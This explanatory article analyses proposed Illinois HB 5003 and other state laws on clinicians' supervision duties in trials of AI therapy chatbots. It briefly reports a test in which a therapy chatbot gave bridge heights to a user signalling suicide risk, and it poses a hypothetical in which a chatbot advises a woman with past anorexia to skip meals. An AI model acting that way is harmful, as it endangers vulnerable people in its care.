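# Licensed clinicians' responsibility for AI systems in clinical trials

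## AI therapy in clinical trials and the duties proposed for clinicians

An AI therapy system is software, usually built on a language model, that converses with a person to treat a mental health problem. When researchers test such a system on people in a clinical trial, lawmakers and ethics boards often require a licensed clinician to stay in charge of the care, but the clinician's specific duties are less settled. The most complete list is in a proposed Illinois law, House Bill 5003 of 2026, which would require the clinician to hold a license, complete training on the system, keep ultimate clinical responsibility, be available to intervene and document the supervision. The bill responds to a problem the Illinois legislature created a year earlier, when it banned AI therapy without explicitly allowing research on it.

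### The systems and the trials

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which in a therapy system is a conversation. The developer supplies standing instructions, such as which kind of therapy to follow and what to do when a person mentions suicide. The person types or speaks, and the model composes a reply from the instructions and the conversation so far. If someone writes that they stayed home because everyone at work despises them, the system might ask what happened the day before, then suggest writing the thought down next to the evidence for and against it, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy. No clinician composes that reply or reads it before the person does, unless the designers have arranged for a clinician to review it first.

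Some systems leave less to the model. A team at the University of Illinois Chicago is developing Lumen, a voice coach for people who are waiting for care. Olu Ajilore, a psychiatry professor on the team, said in IPM Newsroom's *New Illinois law looks to put guardrails on AI in mental health* that people still have to curate and prepare Lumen's answers. A clinician can check a fixed set of answers once, before anyone hears them, but nobody can check in advance the replies that a model composes on the spot. This is a large part of why supervision during a trial matters.

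Many people already use general chatbots as therapists. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert opinion, cites a survey in which one in four Americans preferred a chatbot to a human therapist. It also cautions that such figures measure satisfaction, not clinical effectiveness or long-term outcomes.

To find out whether a treatment works, researchers need a clinical trial, in which they give people the treatment according to a fixed plan and measure the results. In a randomized trial, they assign people at random to receive either the treatment or something else. They can then attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment rather than to differences in who chose it.

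In an imaginary trial of an AI system for depression, the company that built the system pays for the study. This makes it the sponsor, the company or institution that starts, manages or finances a trial. The psychologist who leads the work at a hospital and is responsible for its conduct there is the investigator. Both must follow the protocol, the approved document that specifies who can take part, how they use the system and what the researchers measure. Before anyone enrolls, an institutional review board (IRB), the US committee that must approve research on people and keep it under review, examines the protocol and consent form and decides whether the risks are acceptable. A safety monitoring plan specifies who reviews reports of harm as they come in, how often, and what finding would stop the trial. The participants are the people who enroll. They give their consent, contribute their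 experience of the treatment and bear most of the risk.

An IRB reviews a study at intervals, and a safety monitoring plan may track mostly totals, so neither makes a clinician available when a conversation goes wrong. That role falls to a licensed supervising clinician, sometimes also the investigator, who has duties of responsibility, intervention and documentation. When a language model is used as therapy, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the clinician's role as prescribing the intervention, monitoring its effectiveness and managing adverse events (harmful occurrences during treatment).

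Experts in the same collection disagree about whether such a person must always be present. Arthur Kleinman thinks so, because no one has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. Nicholas Jacobson, whose trial of the chatbot Therabot included human monitoring, would set the level of oversight according to the evidence of safety and efficacy, and thinks no generative system is yet ready to treat diagnosed conditions alone. Hank Greely would drop the requirement for any system whose promoters proved that it did at least as well without a human. All three base their positions on evidence about real outcomes, much of which has to come from trials.

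### What the Illinois Act of 2025 forbids

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, Public Act 104-0054, on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. The state regulator, IDFPR, presented the act in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) as protecting patients from unqualified products and protecting the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. The act's lead sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, had commercial chatbots in mind. He told IPM Newsroom that the law targets apps and websites that present themselves as therapists, much as the state has always regulated people who open a shop and falsely call themselves doctors.

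The Act divides the work of therapy into three kinds: administrative support, such as scheduling and billing; supplementary support, such as keeping notes and tracking progress in anonymized data; and therapeutic communication. A licensed professional may use AI for the first two but keeps full responsibility for what the system produces. Therapeutic communication means any interaction "conducted in a clinical or professional setting" to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioral health concerns. The Act's examples include offering reassurance to someone in distress.

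Section 20 holds the prohibitions. Under subsection (a), no person or company may provide or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under subsection (b), a licensed professional may not allow AI to do any of four things:

- "make independent therapeutic decisions";
- interact directly with clients "in any form of therapeutic communication";
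- generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations without the professional's review and approval;
- "detect emotions or mental states".

The regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

In the imaginary trial, the system talks with participants at a hospital to treat their depression. This is clearly therapeutic communication, and the psychologist who runs the trial violates the ban by allowing it. Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, read the ban as applying even if the patient consents. Close supervision would not exempt the trial either. The Act lets a professional approve AI-written treatment plans, but it contains no such allowance for direct conversation, so a psychologist who watched every line as it appeared would still be letting the AI interact with a client. Nor would removing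 the psychologist solve the problem, because subsection (a) applies when no licensed professional conducts the therapy.

The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but not research. A lawyer might still contend that a trial with narrow entry criteria offers nothing "to the public", or that a participant is not a "client". Szoke and colleagues at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago write that, depending on how the Act is interpreted, the lack of an explicit exemption may prevent researchers from studying whether AI therapy tools are safe and effective. Each violation carries a fine, so a hospital has little reason to volunteer as the test case.

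Szoke and colleagues want AI tools to be accepted into care the way psychotherapies have been, through at least two randomized trials, or strong single-case studies, showing that the tool is harmless and at least as good as an established treatment. They regard the Act as a blanket ban that became necessary because no standard of evidence existed. If they are right, the ban also obstructs the research that could make it unnecessary, at least in Illinois and for systems that converse with patients.

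### House Bill 5003

Morgan, who had sponsored the 2025 Act, filed a corrective bill on February 4, 2026, and it had its first reading in the House on February 10. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026) would add a section 20.1 to the Act. The bill's findings describe academic research under rigorous oversight as "categorically distinct" from commercial AI therapy marketed to consumers. The bill would exempt AI-assisted therapy from section 20's prohibitions if it is provided exclusively within a "qualified research program", and most of the remaining text defines such a program and sets conditions on it.

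Research qualifies only if an academic medical center, meaning a licensed and accredited hospital with ties to a medical school or university, conducts or supervises it. A federally registered IRB must approve the protocol and review the study again at least once a year. The IRB must have expertise in mental health research, AI applications and research ethics, or consult people who do. The study's main purpose must be to produce general scientific knowledge, not to provide routine care or market a product.

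Three of the safeguards concern how the researchers test and use the AI system. They must carry out documented safety testing before any participant uses it. The system must include real-time monitoring that can detect and respond to crises, harmful content and therapeutic errors. The researchers may use the system only to supplement the services of licensed mental health professionals.

Software used to meet the monitoring requirement by picking up signs of a suicidal crisis arguably detects a mental state, which section 20 of the 2025 Act forbids; Szoke and colleagues place risk-flagging tools in the Act's gray area. The exemption would therefore permit this software as well as the therapy. The adjunct requirement, however, would seem to rule out a trial that gave one group only the AI system, though that is the cleanest way to learn what the system does on its own.

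The bill requires participants' informed consent, which must specifically describe the use of AI, the experimental nature of the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Participants must also receive written notice that they can withdraw without penalty, directions for finding a licensed professional outside the study, and access to licensed professionals who can step in during the study. No one could require them to give up standard care as a condition of taking part. The program would need a safety monitoring plan suited to the level of risk, a procedure for reporting adverse events to the IRB, and a record of every safety incident and protocol change.

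Subsection (c) then turns to the clinician. Colorado's law of 2026 also excepts research under IRB oversight, but the account of it in National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* (2026) mentions no comparable list of duties. The Illinois list applies to any "licensed professional participating in a qualified research program", a term that under the Act takes in the psychiatric nurse and leaves out the psychiatrist, as Travis Gilly complains in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The duties, in the bill's order, are these:

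1. The clinician must maintain an "active, unrestricted license in good standing". Someone whose licensing board has restricted their practice could not serve.
2. The clinician must receive training "specific to the artificial intelligence systems used in the research", including their capabilities, limitations and potential risks. A general course on AI would not be enough. The bill sets no number of hours and no test.
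3. The clinician must keep "ultimate clinical responsibility for all care provided to research participants". The words "all care" take in what the system tells a participant at three in the morning as well as what the clinician does in person. The bill leaves the phrase undefined.
4. The clinician must "be available to intervene" when safety concerns arise or when the system's performance is inadequate. Inadequate performance need not be dangerous, so therapy that is merely useless could call for intervention too. The bill fixes no response time, and it does not oblige the clinician to watch conversations as they happen.
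5. The clinician must document "supervision and oversight activities in accordance with the research protocol". The form of the record therefore depends on what the researchers write into the protocol and the IRB accepts.

The bill assigns duties to the medical center, the clinician and the state regulator, and does not use the terms "investigator" or "sponsor". A center or clinician that broke the rules or passed off a commercial service as research would face civil penalties, referral to the licensing boards and a bar of at least two years on new exemptions, and the program would immediately lose its exemption. The bill's list of sanctions does not mention the company that built the system, although the general fines in the 2025 Act can apply to corporations.

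Medical centers would have to register each program within 30 days of IRB approval and report every year on participant numbers, serious adverse events and findings. The regulator would have to give the General Assembly an evaluation by July 1, 2029. The section would expire on January 1, 2030, so legislators would have six months after the evaluation deadline to decide whether to renew it.

ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, supported the bill but asked that it also exempt products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its letter of March 26, 2026 pointed out that patients could use a product while researchers were still developing it and then lose access once the FDA had cleared it (ATA Action, 2026). This objection about access seems right. But the research exemption is justified largely by the safeguards around the product, which include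 a clinician with defined duties, an IRB, and a plan for monitoring harm. FDA clearance would not by itself put those safeguards in place, so exempting cleared products needs a separate justification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Health Care Licenses Committee on March 4 and to the Healthcare AI Subcommittee on March 16. The committee canceled a hearing set for March 27, and the bill went back to the House Rules Committee that day under Rule 19(a). This looks more like a missed deadline than a judgment on its merits, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Bob Morgan (D)* shows the same entry for the same day on a dozen of Morgan's other bills.

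That list, which covers actions up to July 10, 2026, records nothing further for HB 5003. In October, National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) still cited the 2025 Act as the law in Illinois and mentioned no amendment. In December, CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reported that a lame-duck session remained before a new General Assembly takes office, so legislators have one more chance to act on the bill. Unfinished bills do not carry over to the new Assembly. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Bob Morgan (D)* marks the previous Assembly's unfinished bills "Session Sine Die", dated January 7, 2025. HB 5003 will presumably lapse in the same way in January 2027 unless the House takes it up first.

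## Which clinicians and which studies the duties cover

The duties in HB 5003 apply only to a clinician who meets the definition of a "licensed professional" and works on a study that meets the definition of a "qualified research program". Someone who isn't a licensed professional can work on the trial without having these duties. If the study isn't a qualified research program, it gets no exemption and the 2025 ban still applies to it.

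### Who counts as a licensed professional

Legislators put duties on clinicians partly because licensing boards have authority over them, so it matters a good deal which clinicians a statute covers. In *Testimony of Kristina Lunner*, Lunner (2026), speaking for Maine's licensing department, told legislators that the department has jurisdiction over the individuals it licenses but not over the technology.

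Illinois's 2025 Act defines a licensed professional as someone who holds a valid license "issued by this State" to provide therapy or psychotherapy. It then lists nine kinds of clinician: clinical psychologists, two grades of social worker, two grades of professional counselor, marriage and family therapists, some alcohol and drug counselors, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. A tenth entry covers any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". This exception appears to exclude psychiatrists, who are physicians. If it limited only the tenth entry and psychiatrists still met the general definition, it would have no effect. ATA Action also reads the Act as excluding physicians.

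Suppose a psychologist and a psychiatrist lead the imaginary depression trial together. HB 5003 places all five duties on the psychologist and none on the psychiatrist, who may well be the senior of the two. The psychiatrist still benefits fully from the exemption, because it covers the therapy services, whoever provides them.

If the psychiatrist leads the trial alone, the result depends on the meaning of "licensed mental health professionals," which the bill doesn't define. Participants must have access to such professionals, who can intervene. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, it includes psychiatrists, and a trial staffed only by psychiatrists would qualify even though nobody on it had the duties. If it instead means "licensed professional" in the Act's sense, the trial has to add a psychologist, nurse or social worker, who would hold ultimate responsibility for care that a psychiatrist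 directs. Neither result looks intended. The psychiatrist would still answer to the medical board under ordinary medical standards, and an IRB could require the protocol to give the same duties to whoever leads the trial. Legislators could also add "or physician" to subsection (c). That would be cleaner than deleting the exception from the Act, because deleting it would bring psychiatrists under the 2025 ban on letting AI talk with clients.

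The definition also covers people it probably should not. Subsection (c) applies to any licensed professional "participating" in the program, not just to one designated supervisor. Read literally, it gives a social worker who only conducts the intake interviews ultimate clinical responsibility for all care, alongside the psychologist.

Other states define the covered clinicians differently. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), known as Act 156, lists physicians, psychologists, social workers, counselors, peer support providers and unlicensed psychotherapists as mental health professionals. If HB 5003 used Vermont's definition, its duties would apply to the psychiatrist, but also to the unlicensed psychotherapist, who could not meet the first duty. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence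 Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) covers anyone with a state license, credential or certification to provide therapy, with no exception for physicians. Maine's law also covers physicians. Kuhn (2026), in *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*, listed physicians and osteopathic physicians among six types of provider, and the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a new section at the number the state's medical board had suggested for its own chapter.

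### Which studies count as research

The federal rules on research with people, which HB 5003 cites, define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A clinic that follows a protocol to find out whether a chatbot relieves depression is doing research, but one that gives the chatbot to all its clients and checks the records to improve its own service is not, even though it collects data. In addition to its other conditions, HB 5003 requires that developing or contributing to generalizable knowledge be the primary purpose of the work.

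Four states enacted research exceptions in 2026, and all four are much shorter. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), signed on June 3, lets clinicians take part in developing, testing or evaluating an AI system solely for research. An IRB registered with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must oversee the work, and no one may offer the system to consumers or use it for psychotherapy outside the research setting. The statute doesn't require training, availability to intervene or a record of supervision. In ordinary practice, a Colorado clinician must take part in real time whenever an AI system talks with a client. The research exception removes that rule and doesn't replace it with another form of supervision.

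Vermont's exception, signed on June 17, is looser still. It allows a company or other entity to offer AI mental health services as part of an approved "institutional review board or privacy board study", and it lists no duties for a clinician in such a study. Under the federal health privacy rule it cites, a privacy board decides whether researchers may use people's health records without their authorization, and does not have to consider whether a treatment is safe. Vermont's exception does not seem to require a full IRB review, though other federal rules may require one for the same trial.

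Rhode Island's Act took effect on June 22, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The Act does not apply to research that meets federal rules on consent or de-identified data and has the approval of a healthcare facility's own IRB, so it imposes no supervision duties on those studies. Maine's law, signed on April 13, exempts an AI intervention used solely within an approved research project, according to *Maine*, a page in the law firm Orrick's tracker of state AI laws. The page mentions no duties for the clinician, but it is brief and could omit a condition.

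In these states, how closely a clinician supervises depends mostly on what the IRB requires. This flexibility has some value, because an IRB can demand more for people with recent suicidal thoughts than for people with mild insomnia, and a statute can hardly foresee every protocol. But two IRBs can reach different answers about the same trial, and none of the three statutes requires the board to know anything about AI or mental health, whereas HB 5003 would. HB 5003 also sets a minimum that a medical center could not negotiate away, though much of that minimum is vague.

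### California's vetoed bill

California nearly passed a law that might have repeated Illinois's omission of a research exemption. Senate Bill 903 would have barred AI from direct psychotherapeutic communication unless the FDA had cleared the product, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the April 7 version lists exemptions for religious counseling, peer support, self-help materials and AI used only for training or simulations, but none for research. Holland & Knight's account of the final bill mentions no research exemption either. If legislators never added one, the exception for FDA-cleared products would have helped researchers little, because trials usually test systems that the agency has not yet cleared.

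LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, because he considered it too broad. He said it would harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy and would require clinicians to approve even routine screening decisions. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, plans to reintroduce it in the session that opens on December 7, National Law Review reports.

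Newsom did sign AB 1979. Starting in January 2027, it forbids healthcare providers from letting AI independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals. Holland & Knight mentions an exemption for administrative tools but not one for trials. A California hospital that wants to test a chatbot as a therapist may therefore have a legal problem even without SB 903.

### Hard cases

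A start-up might recruit participants online, pay a commercial IRB to review its protocol and hire a psychologist to supervise, with no hospital involved. HB 5003 would not protect this trial, however good the supervision, because an academic medical center must conduct or supervise the research. The start-up could look for a center willing to supervise. It would then have to show that the study's primary purpose was general knowledge and not marketing, which would be awkward because the trial serves both purposes. The company needs the results to win FDA clearance and sell the product. The bill requires plans to publish the findings in a peer-reviewed form, and a firm commitment to publish them whether good or bad would be decent evidence that general knowledge was the primary purpose.

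The same trial would qualify in Colorado if HHS had registered the IRB, unless the start-up was already selling the system to consumers. It would apparently not qualify in Rhode Island, because its IRB is commercial and does not belong to a healthcare facility.

HB 5003 does not forbid an unlicensed research assistant from reading the transcripts each morning and passing worrying ones to the psychologist. Because the assistant is unlicensed, the duties stay with the psychologist, who has to answer for any message the assistant overlooks. The assistant also has no license for a board to suspend. However, the assistant could not intervene, since the bill reserves that role for licensed mental health professionals. Even a kind reply to a distressed participant could be prohibited, because the 2025 Act counts reassurance in a professional setting as therapeutic communication.

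Trainees are harder to classify, since they often do skilled clinical work before they hold a full license. Lunner asked Maine's legislators to say whether their bill covered temporary and conditional licensees. The April version of California's SB 903 counted several kinds of associate and trainee as licensed professionals. The Illinois definition requires a valid state license to provide therapy, so it excludes a doctoral student in psychology who has none.

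A participant who enrolled in Chicago might open the app while traveling in Nevada, which bars companies from making AI mental health chatbots available. HB 5003 could lift only Illinois's prohibitions. The psychologist's Illinois license may not cover the session either, because states generally treat therapy as taking place where the patient is. Interstate compacts let some psychologists treat patients across state lines, but they address the clinician's license, not a state's ban on the software. The researchers could write into the protocol that the app pauses outside Illinois, but they would then need a plan for participants who have a crisis while it is paused. Clinicians can also be bound by their own state's rules when they work elsewhere. Vermont, for example, may discipline a licensee for prohibited uses of AI inside or outside the state.

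A participant whose depression has lifted may want to keep using the system when the trial ends, but HB 5003 would not allow it. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the exemption covers only services within an approved protocol and with active IRB approval, and it excludes clinical services outside a research context. The researchers could plan an extension phase in which participants keep the system and the team studies whether the benefit lasts. The extension would have to be real research, with the same review and the same duties for the clinician, and it would lose the exemption when the section expires in 2030. The bill entitles participants to information about licensed professionals outside the study, but that may be little help to someone who joined because those professionals had long waiting lists.

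### Software that the FDA has cleared

The last case resembles ATA Action's complaint about patients who lose access to a product once the FDA clears it. The group argues that a cleared product has met a higher standard than one still under study. Its makers must maintain quality management systems, meet cybersecurity requirements and report adverse events, and healthcare practitioners control access to it. By the group's count, the FDA has cleared more than 20 digital therapeutics (software that treats a condition) since 2017. Some patients in Illinois already use them.

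Several other states make exceptions for AI tools that the FDA has cleared. Rhode Island exempts any such tool, and Vermont lets a mental health professional prescribe or recommend one. According to Orrick, Maine excepts interventions that HHS has authorized, which presumably includes those authorized by the FDA, since it is part of HHS. Colorado exempts an FDA-cleared product only if it does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, which seems to rule out software cleared to treat depression.

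The argument for keeping Illinois's exemption narrow is consumer protection. If any company could call its customers research participants, the 2025 ban would have little effect. HB 5003 therefore forbids medical centers to advertise AI therapy as a routine service or to charge participants fees that the IRB has not permitted, and it excludes services provided mainly for revenue. This worry is reasonable. Kuhn told Maine's legislators that some people turn to therapy apps because they cannot find or afford a therapist, and a free "study" would attract the same people. Kuhn also described a test in which a therapy chatbot listed the heights of New York's tall bridges after researchers told it they had lost their job and asked about the bridges.

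This is a good reason to define research strictly, but it is a weak argument against a product that the FDA has examined and continues to regulate. For such a product, the main question is how much clinical supervision should remain after clearance, and ATA Action's two proposed amendments differ on this. Its preferred version would exempt cleared products from the entire Act, including the requirement that a licensed professional conduct the therapy. The second, based on SB 903, would let a cleared product talk with clients if a licensed professional conducts, orders or prescribes the therapy. The second is better because at least one clinician has to decide that the product suits the patient, although a prescriber need not be available when a conversation goes wrong. The Act's definition of "licensed professional" would also have to change, because it currently excludes psychiatrists, who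 therefore could not prescribe the therapy. ATA Action wants the definition clarified in any case.

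## What ultimate clinical responsibility means

Ultimate clinical responsibility, which HB 5003 requires but doesn't define, is best understood as the duty to answer for all the care a participant receives, including care that other people or an AI system carry out. The clinician must check in advance that the care is likely to be good enough and correct it if it isn't. Afterwards, the clinician owes the participant an explanation and may also owe one to the IRB or a licensing board. The word "ultimate" means that the clinician keeps this duty even after delegating the work.

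Suppose a woman in the depression trial has a history of anorexia, which nobody asked about when she enrolled. At two in the morning, while the psychologist who supervises the system is asleep, she tells the system that she has eaten too much and feels disgusting. It replies sympathetically, then suggests that she skip breakfast and start counting calories, which is dangerous advice for someone with her history.

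### Related kinds of responsibility

The system, not the psychologist, composed the reply, but that alone does little to settle whether the psychologist is responsible for it. People readily accept that a physician in charge of a ward is responsible for injections that nurses give.

The psychologist did not necessarily cause the harm either. The causes might include how the model learned to talk about food, a standing instruction to encourage healthy habits, a gap in the screening interview and the illness itself. The engineer who wrote the instruction helped cause the harm but has no clinical responsibility for the woman. People discover the causes of harm afterward, but lawmakers and IRBs can assign clinical responsibility before the first participant enrolls.

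Legal liability is an obligation to pay damages or suffer a penalty. In a malpractice suit, a court generally asks whether the clinician fell below the profession's standard of care and whether that failure caused the harm. If the psychologist had planned the screening carefully, called the woman at eight in the morning, corrected the advice and arranged a medical examination, they might have taken full responsibility for her care and owe her no damages. HB 5003, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, adds its own penalties but still lets licensing boards discipline clinicians who violate professional standards of care. It does not provide for damages to a participant, so ordinary negligence law would govern those.

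The investigator is responsible for the conduct of the trial, which means following the protocol, obtaining consent, reporting harm and keeping reliable data. After the night in question, the investigator has to find out whether the interviewer applied the entry criteria and whether the event needs reporting. An investigator can fail in this responsibility, for example by losing consent forms, even if every participant receives excellent care. In a small trial, one psychologist may have both responsibilities, which makes them easy to confuse.

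The sponsor is responsible for the product. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), which sets out US rules for trials of medical devices, requires the sponsor to choose qualified investigators, give them the information they need and monitor the study. The sponsor must also immediately evaluate any unanticipated adverse effect of the device. If it finds an unreasonable risk to participants, it must end the parts of the study that present the risk within five working days, and no later than 15 working days after it was first notified of the effect. The psychologist can take one woman off the system, but usually only the sponsor can change the instruction that produced the advice. A professor who builds a chatbot and then tests it on patients is a "sponsor-investigator" under these rules and has both sets of obligations.

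### The rule in ICH E6(R3)

Good clinical practice is an international standard for running trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry groups, writes the guideline for it. The current edition is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under principle 1.5, a qualified physician should have overall responsibility for the medical care participants receive in connection with the trial and for medical decisions made on their behalf. A dentist can take this role where appropriate, as can another qualified healthcare professional where local rules allow. Other qualified professionals may deliver the care and carry out the decisions.

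A more detailed provision requires the responsible professional to be an investigator or sub-investigator, which means someone who works on the trial. A hospital therefore could not satisfy the guideline by naming an eminent psychiatrist who never sees the data.

The allowance for other healthcare professionals matters for AI therapy because psychologists lead many therapy trials. The FDA's *Investigator Responsibilities* (2009), which relies on an older edition of the guideline, recommends that a physician or dentist be responsible for all trial-related medical decisions and care "in all cases". Under the current edition, a psychologist could have overall responsibility if state law permitted it, but would still need a physician for some of the work, such as examining the woman's heart and testing her blood if she skips meals for four days and faints. The FDA gives the example of a specialist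 who places a stent in a patient's neck artery. If the patient has a stroke, the specialist should assess the patient and then arrange for a neurologist to take over.

The guideline does not formally govern chatbot trials, because a footnote limits "investigational products" to drugs, vaccines and similar products. But IRBs can apply the same rule to other studies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB's *Additional Requirements for Clinical Trials (ICH-GCP)* repeats the wording on medical care and delegation almost unchanged, and another board could ask for the same wording in the protocol of an AI trial.

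### What a clinician may delegate

Under E6(R3), an investigator may delegate trial activities to other persons or parties but "retains the ultimate responsibility". The investigator must make sure they are qualified and properly informed, and must oversee them. The oversight should match the risk to participants and the importance of the data. The guideline also calls for a record of who has received which tasks.

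According to its guidance, when the FDA judges an investigator's supervision, it considers whether staff were qualified and adequately trained for their tasks, whether the investigator stayed involved throughout the trial, and whether anyone oversaw outside contractors as far as reasonably possible. Its inspectors have found unqualified people taking medical histories, performing physical examinations, obtaining consent, evaluating adverse events and assessing the study's main outcomes. A protocol can also be stricter than the law. If state law allows a physician assistant to perform an examination but the protocol reserves it for a physician, a physician must do it.

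An investigator who delegates a task to an expert still has to supervise it. The FDA recommends a plan for overseeing even highly qualified staff, which might include regular meetings, sitting in on selected assessments or repeating some of them independently. The investigator is accountable for regulatory violations that result from inadequate supervision. This standard is narrower than answering for every mistake as if the investigator had made it, and it is probably the fairest reading of HB 5003 too. On that reading, a clinician breaches the duty to "maintain" responsibility by giving it up, for instance by signing the forms without ever looking at a transcript, but not merely because the system gives one bad reply.

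It is less clear whether using an AI system counts as delegation, because the rules on delegation cover people and organizations, not software. In a trial, the system is also what is being tested, which makes it look more like a drug than a nurse. A physician who gives a trial drug is responsible for choosing suitable patients and for watching for and treating side effects, but not for the drug's chemistry. Unlike a drug, however, the system holds conversations, and what it told the woman at two in the morning would clearly have been care if a nurse had said it.

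The FDA guidance covers two arrangements that fall between these cases. When a sponsor hires a central laboratory to run blood tests, the sponsor is responsible for the laboratory's competence, but the investigator should still check for results that don't fit the patient and contact the sponsor about possible errors. When a device manufacturer's employees, called field clinical engineers, give technical help during procedures, the investigator should supervise them, although the sponsor pays them, because their presence can affect both the data and the participants' welfare. The protocol should describe what the engineers do, and the consent form should too if they meet participants face to face.

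An AI therapy system is like the laboratory in that the sponsor controls how it works. In its conversations, though, it is more like the engineer, because it deals with participants directly and can hurt them by what it tells them. An IRB that followed the engineer comparison would leave the design to the sponsor but require the clinician to supervise everything the system does with a participant.

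### Investigator rules in the United States and Europe

Two nearly identical federal regulations state the general duties of investigators: 21 CFR 312.60 for drugs, reproduced in the FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*, and 21 CFR 812.100 for devices. Each makes the investigator responsible for following the signed commitments, the research plan and the regulations, for protecting the rights, safety and welfare of people "under the investigator's care", and for controlling the drug or device being studied. Neither requires the investigator to be a physician.

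The device rules are stricter about supervision than the drug rules. A drug investigator promises to conduct the study personally or supervise it. A device investigator promises to supervise all testing that involves people, and under eCFR section 812.110(c) may allow the device to be used only with participants under the investigator's supervision. Software intended to treat depression will often count as a device. The rules do not define supervision, but it can hardly mean constant observation, since patients use many devices at home.

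Devices that do not pose a significant risk are subject to fewer requirements. The sponsor explains to the IRB why the device belongs in this group, and the IRB can disagree. These requirements still include consent, monitoring by the sponsor and some records, but not section 812.110, which contains the explicit supervision rule. The IRB's judgment about risk therefore helps decide whether that rule applies. A chatbot for depressed people looks like a significant-risk device, because it treats a serious illness and a bad reply could contribute to serious harm. A sponsor might argue that a system for mild low mood, with a good crisis procedure, does not pose a significant risk.

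European law puts more weight on the investigator's profession. Article 49 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires the investigator to be a medical doctor or a member of a profession that the country recognizes as providing the necessary scientific knowledge and experience in patient care. Whether a psychologist may lead a trial therefore depends on the country. Others involved in conducting the trial need suitable education, training and experience.

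The Clinical Trials Regulation covers medicines, so AI therapy software would more likely come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under that law, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a qualified doctor is responsible for participants' medical care or, where appropriate, a dentist or another person entitled by national law to provide it. This rule is close to the ICH principle and applies directly to devices.

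### Four statutory wordings

State legislators have described clinicians' responsibility for AI in very different ways. The table applies four of their wordings to the woman's case. It disregards the research exemptions in Rhode Island and Colorado, which would keep these provisions from applying to many trials.

| Wording | What the clinician answers for | Result for the advice at night |
|---|---|---|
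| Illinois, HB 5003: "ultimate clinical responsibility for all care provided to research participants" | All care, including the system's replies | The psychologist answers for the advice |
| Vermont, House draft: duty to "review, approve, and remain legally accountable for any use" of AI | Every use of AI in the service | The psychologist is accountable, and may have breached the duty by letting an unread reply through |
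| Rhode Island: "clinical judgement and reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs" | The decision to use the system and the oversight of its use | The psychologist answers for the screening and the night arrangements, but not for the advice if the vendor controls it |
| Colorado: no liability under one section for "defects in, or failures of" a system attributable to its developer or deployer | The provision does not assign clinical responsibility | The section creates no liability for such a defect; other law decides the rest |

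The Illinois wording is the broadest and the simplest for the participant, because whatever goes wrong, at least one licensed person cannot blame the software.

The Vermont wording comes from the House-passed version of the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026). It is the only one of the four that defines clinical responsibility, but the definition is seriously ambiguous. If "any use" means each reply, the psychologist must read every message before the participant does, so the AI could not converse at night. If it means the general decision to use AI in someone's treatment, the psychologist could approve the system once, at enrollment, and remain accountable for what followed. The first reading fits the House version better, because that version also barred professionals from letting AI make treatment decisions independently and had no exception for research.

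The definition did not become law. *Side-by-side summary* (McLinn, 2026), a comparison for legislators, shows that the Senate's version omitted the entire chapter that contained it. The law that the governor signed, *No. 156* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), lets professionals use AI tools if they review and approve "any mental health services". This keeps part of the House's idea but drops the words "legally accountable". The change gives Vermont clinicians little protection, because the Act preserves every other remedy in statute and common law, including malpractice suits.

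Rhode Island's wording treats the system more like a product. The text published by the Rhode Island General Assembly applies when a professional uses AI for support tasks or lets it talk with a patient in an established, consenting relationship. The clinician is responsible for judgment and oversight, while the vendor remains responsible for design and outputs. Because everything a chatbot tells a patient is an output, this exception could remove the therapy itself from the clinician's responsibility. Much would depend on who controls the outputs. If the psychologist's own team wrote the instruction about healthy habits, the resulting advice is hardly "vendor-controlled". If the company wrote it, the company may be responsible for a defective product, but no clinician is responsible for the diet advice as care.

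Even then, the psychologist would have to justify their own decisions. Enrolling someone without asking about eating disorders is a failure of clinical judgment, and leaving the system unmonitored all night might not be reasonable oversight. Rhode Island also makes clinicians responsible for monitoring safety and intervening when clients disclose that they use AI software on their own initiative. A clinician who learns of the diet advice therefore could not ignore it just because a vendor's program had produced it.

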